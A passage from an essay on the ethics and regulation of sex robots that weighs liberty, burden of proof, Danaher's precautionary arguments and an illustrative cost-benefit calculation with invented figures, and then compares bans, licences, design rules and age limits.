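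Finally, a ban takes away a choice. In an extract in the University of Manitoba's *Sex with robots, the moral and legal implications*, McArthur says that people who think sex outside a loving relationship is wrong even for consenting adults may live by that view, but everyone else should be equally free to reject it. He told Turner, in *The pros and cons of having sex with robots*, that some people may one day identify as preferring sex through technology. If he is right, a ban would restrict a sexual minority. Its members could reasonably object even if a psychologist showed that they would be equally happy without the robots, just as most people would object if the state chose their spouse, even if it chose well.

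### Who has to prove what

Nobody knows how sex robots affect third parties, so whether a ban is justified depends largely on who has to produce the evidence. A ban needs stronger evidence than a milder measure does, and Danaher and colleagues add that liberal states should presume against banning new technologies, especially those for personal use.

This presumption is reasonable because victims of a wrongly permitted product may come forward, while people who would have benefited from a wrongly banned one may never find out, so nobody complains and the mistake lasts. The presumption should still be weaker when people would lose little from a ban, since a mistaken ban then does less damage. The argument from absent welfare costs is therefore partly right, in that such a ban needs less evidence, though it still needs some.

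In 2014, Danaher applied a different rule to childlike robots and those that simulate refusal. If using them made real offences more likely, the case for a ban would be stronger. If it made offences less likely, that benefit would outweigh his moral objection. If the effect was unclear, his objection would stand, and he thought there might even be "a weak reason" to count the uncertainty in favour of criminalisation, particularly for robots that simulate refusal.

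Danaher's reason comes from Leslie Green, who points out that women who have never been attacked still plan their lives around the fear of rape, by avoiding certain places or going out at different times. Danaher infers that society already has a serious problem with consent and should not risk making it worse. He anticipates the objection that his argument assumes a link between robots and real assaults, and answers that he is only describing how to handle a risk.

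Unclear evidence leaves risks on both sides. A robot that might encourage rape might also prevent some rapes, and Danaher himself says that any reduction would be worth having. Telling legislators to avoid risk doesn't help until someone shows that one outcome is more likely or more serious than the other. Harm is perhaps more plausible than benefit if a machine rewards its user for ignoring "no". But then the plausibility of harm supports the ban, and the lack of clear evidence adds no further support.

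It also matters why the evidence is unclear, which Danaher's rule doesn't take into account. Fifty good studies with mixed results would probably rule out a large effect, so there would be less to fear. No one has run good studies on sex robots, so the effect could still be large, but there is also much more to learn, and a ban would make learning it harder.

Green hopes the law can teach men to take refusals seriously, which is a separate argument for banning robots that simulate refusal. This argument is about the ban's effect on men in general, so the lack of evidence about users doesn't count against it. But most men will never own such a robot or hear of the law, and teaching about consent in schools would reach far more of them.

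Danaher usually prefers experiment to precaution. He has proposed releasing sex robots gradually while researchers study their effects, and in 2015 he wrote on Philosophical Disquisitions that he leaned toward permitting most types and restricting a few. One can reconcile most of this, since he favours experiment where he sees no strong moral objection and precaution where he does. Even in 2014 he wanted researchers to look carefully for any reduction in offences. But the suggestion that uncertainty counts toward a ban doesn't fit his case for gradual trials, which is that uncertainty is a reason to investigate.

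### An example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic can show how these considerations interact. All the numbers below are invented. They are in years of healthy life, a unit health economists use to compare very different benefits and harms.

Suppose a country has 10,000 users with one robot each. After allowing for substitutes, each user would lose 0.01 years, or a little under four days, under a ban, for a total of 100 years. Lost liberty and enforcement would add another 20, bringing the total loss to 120 years.

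Suppose also that using a robot raises each user's chance of seriously harming someone by 0.0005, and that each victim loses 10 years as a result. Among 10,000 users, the expected result is five extra victims and a total loss of 50 years. The ban prevents that loss but causes a loss of 120 years, so on these figures it does more harm than good.

If users lose nothing, the ban costs 20 and still prevents 50, so it is worth having. If using a robot also has no effect on other people, the ban costs 20 and prevents nothing. It is then a bad law, like the law against odd socks, even though no user is worse off.

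If each of the 10,000 robots also has a 0.001 chance of being sentient and suffering a harm of 5 years, the ban would prevent another 50 expected years of harm (10,000 × 0.001 × 5).

| Invented assumptions | The ban costs | The ban prevents | The ban prevents, if robots might be sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users lose well-being, and use endangers others | 120 | 50 | 100 |
| Users lose nothing, and use endangers others | 20 | 50 | 100 |
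| Users lose nothing, and use has no effect on others | 20 | 0 | 50 |

The chance of sentience changes the verdict only in the bottom row, where it makes an otherwise pointless ban worthwhile. It does this even though each robot is almost certainly not a victim, so it matters whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. At one in a billion, it would add 0.00005 years, or less than half an hour. Anything good in the robot's life also has to be subtracted from the harm of 5, since a ban would prevent that too.

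Robots of the same design are probably either all sentient or all not. The extra 50 years therefore represent a 99.9 percent chance that no robot is harmed and a 0.1 percent chance that 50,000 years are lost. Someone especially keen to avoid disasters might give that gamble more weight than a certain loss of 50 years.

Small changes to other assumptions matter just as much. If the robots have no chance of being sentient, the ban breaks even when each user loses 0.003 years of healthy life, about a day. The verdict therefore depends on whether having a robot is worth one day of healthy life to its owner or four, which nobody has measured. It also depends on how many users comply. Even if users lose nothing, a ban that gets fewer than 40 percent of them to give up their robots saves less than the 20 years of healthy life it takes away.

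A small harm spread across many women could outweigh everything else. If sex robots made 30 million women each lose the equivalent of one minute of healthy life, the total would be about 57 years, more than the loss to the five direct victims. No survey could detect a loss that small, so a real calculation might leave out its largest item.

### What the sums leave out

The example adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A hundred users who lose four days each count for about as much as one person who loses a year. But the users chose to buy a robot, while a person attacked by one of them had no say in the matter. Many people think no amount of small pleasures can make up for a rape, and they would support the ban even if it caused losses of 120 and prevented losses of 50.

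Applied strictly, however, that view would also require banning alcohol, which almost certainly contributes to far more assaults than sex robots do. Users have a complaint too, because in the example 10,000 people lose their robots to prevent five offences, when the state could instead punish the offenders. Punishment is usually fairer, though it comes too late for the victims.

Adding up harms also gives no weight to wrongs that harm nobody. The man who secretly owns a sex robot that copies his colleague wrongs her even if she is never worse off, but the total leaves that wrong out. It also leaves out the contempt for women that some people think simulated rape shows. One could assign a number to private contempt, but it would be even less reliable than the other figures.

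It is also not obvious that every pleasure should count. Jeremy Bentham counted them all, while the economist John Harsanyi, also a utilitarian, excluded those that come from malice or sadism. On Harsanyi's approach, the lost pleasure of a user who enjoys simulated rape might not count at all, and there would seem to be less to weigh against banning that feature. Danaher reaches a similar result by a different argument, since he doubts that making users happier would be enough to defeat the case for criminalising these robots.

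The figure of 20 for liberty and enforcement is the least satisfactory. Police time has a price, but there is no accepted way to convert freedom from state interference into years of health, so people who disagree about sex robots may simply choose different numbers.

### Other measures

A general ban covers every sex robot, but a few kinds may cause most of the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 10,000 users have robots that simulate refusal, and that these robots account for half of the 50 years lost. Banning that feature might cause each of these users to lose 0.01 years, and enforcement might add a loss of 5 years in total. The narrower ban would then cause a loss of 15 years and prevent a loss of 25, whereas the general ban would cause a loss of 120 and prevent a loss of 50. If the harm were spread evenly across users, the narrower ban would prevent a loss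 of only 5 years and wouldn't be worthwhile.

Mizrak defends this kind of targeted rule as harm reduction, an approach she traces to Bentham. He asked whether gay sex did any harm and whether the laws against it reduced that harm. Mizrak applies the same test to sex robots and concludes that better design, including a way for the robot to signal consent, would preserve most of the benefits. Her conclusion is a reasonable guess, since she has no data on users.

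| Measure | What it could address | What adult users lose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sale | Harm from use or marketing in general | New robots | Needs evidence that most robots do harm |
| Ban on possession | The same, including robots already in homes | Their robots and some privacy | Police have to search homes |
| Licences for makers | Effects that nobody has studied | Some choice, and money if prices rise | Regulators may not know what to look for |
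| Licences for owners | Dangerous users | Anonymity | Someone could leak or misuse the register |
| Design rules | A particular feature, such as simulated refusal | That feature | Owners can change the software |
| Age limits | Effects on young people | Almost nothing | Online sellers have to check ages |

Licensing manufacturers best suits the present lack of evidence, because a regulator could use licences to enforce the gradual trials that Danaher proposed and make companies pay for independent research. Licensing owners is much harder to defend, because it would create a list of people who have sex with robots, and a government has no good way of predicting which of them are dangerous.

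Danaher and McArthur suggested to The Irish Times that the law might limit the age of buyers. The evidence for such a limit is indirect. Mizrak cites a study in which boys who had seen violent pornography were two to three times as likely as other boys to report sexual violence toward someone they were dating. Like other surveys of pornography use, the study doesn't show whether the viewing or the violence came first. But an age limit hardly needs stronger evidence, because it takes nothing from adults and only makes young people wait. The price of a robot already keeps most teenagers from buying one, so the limit would matter more for a brothel that rents robots out.

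They also mentioned rules against hacking and against copying people who object. The claim that a ban would reduce no one's welfare comes closest to being true for unauthorised copies, because a buyer can choose a different face and lose very little. The main justification for banning such copies is that making one wrongs the person copied.
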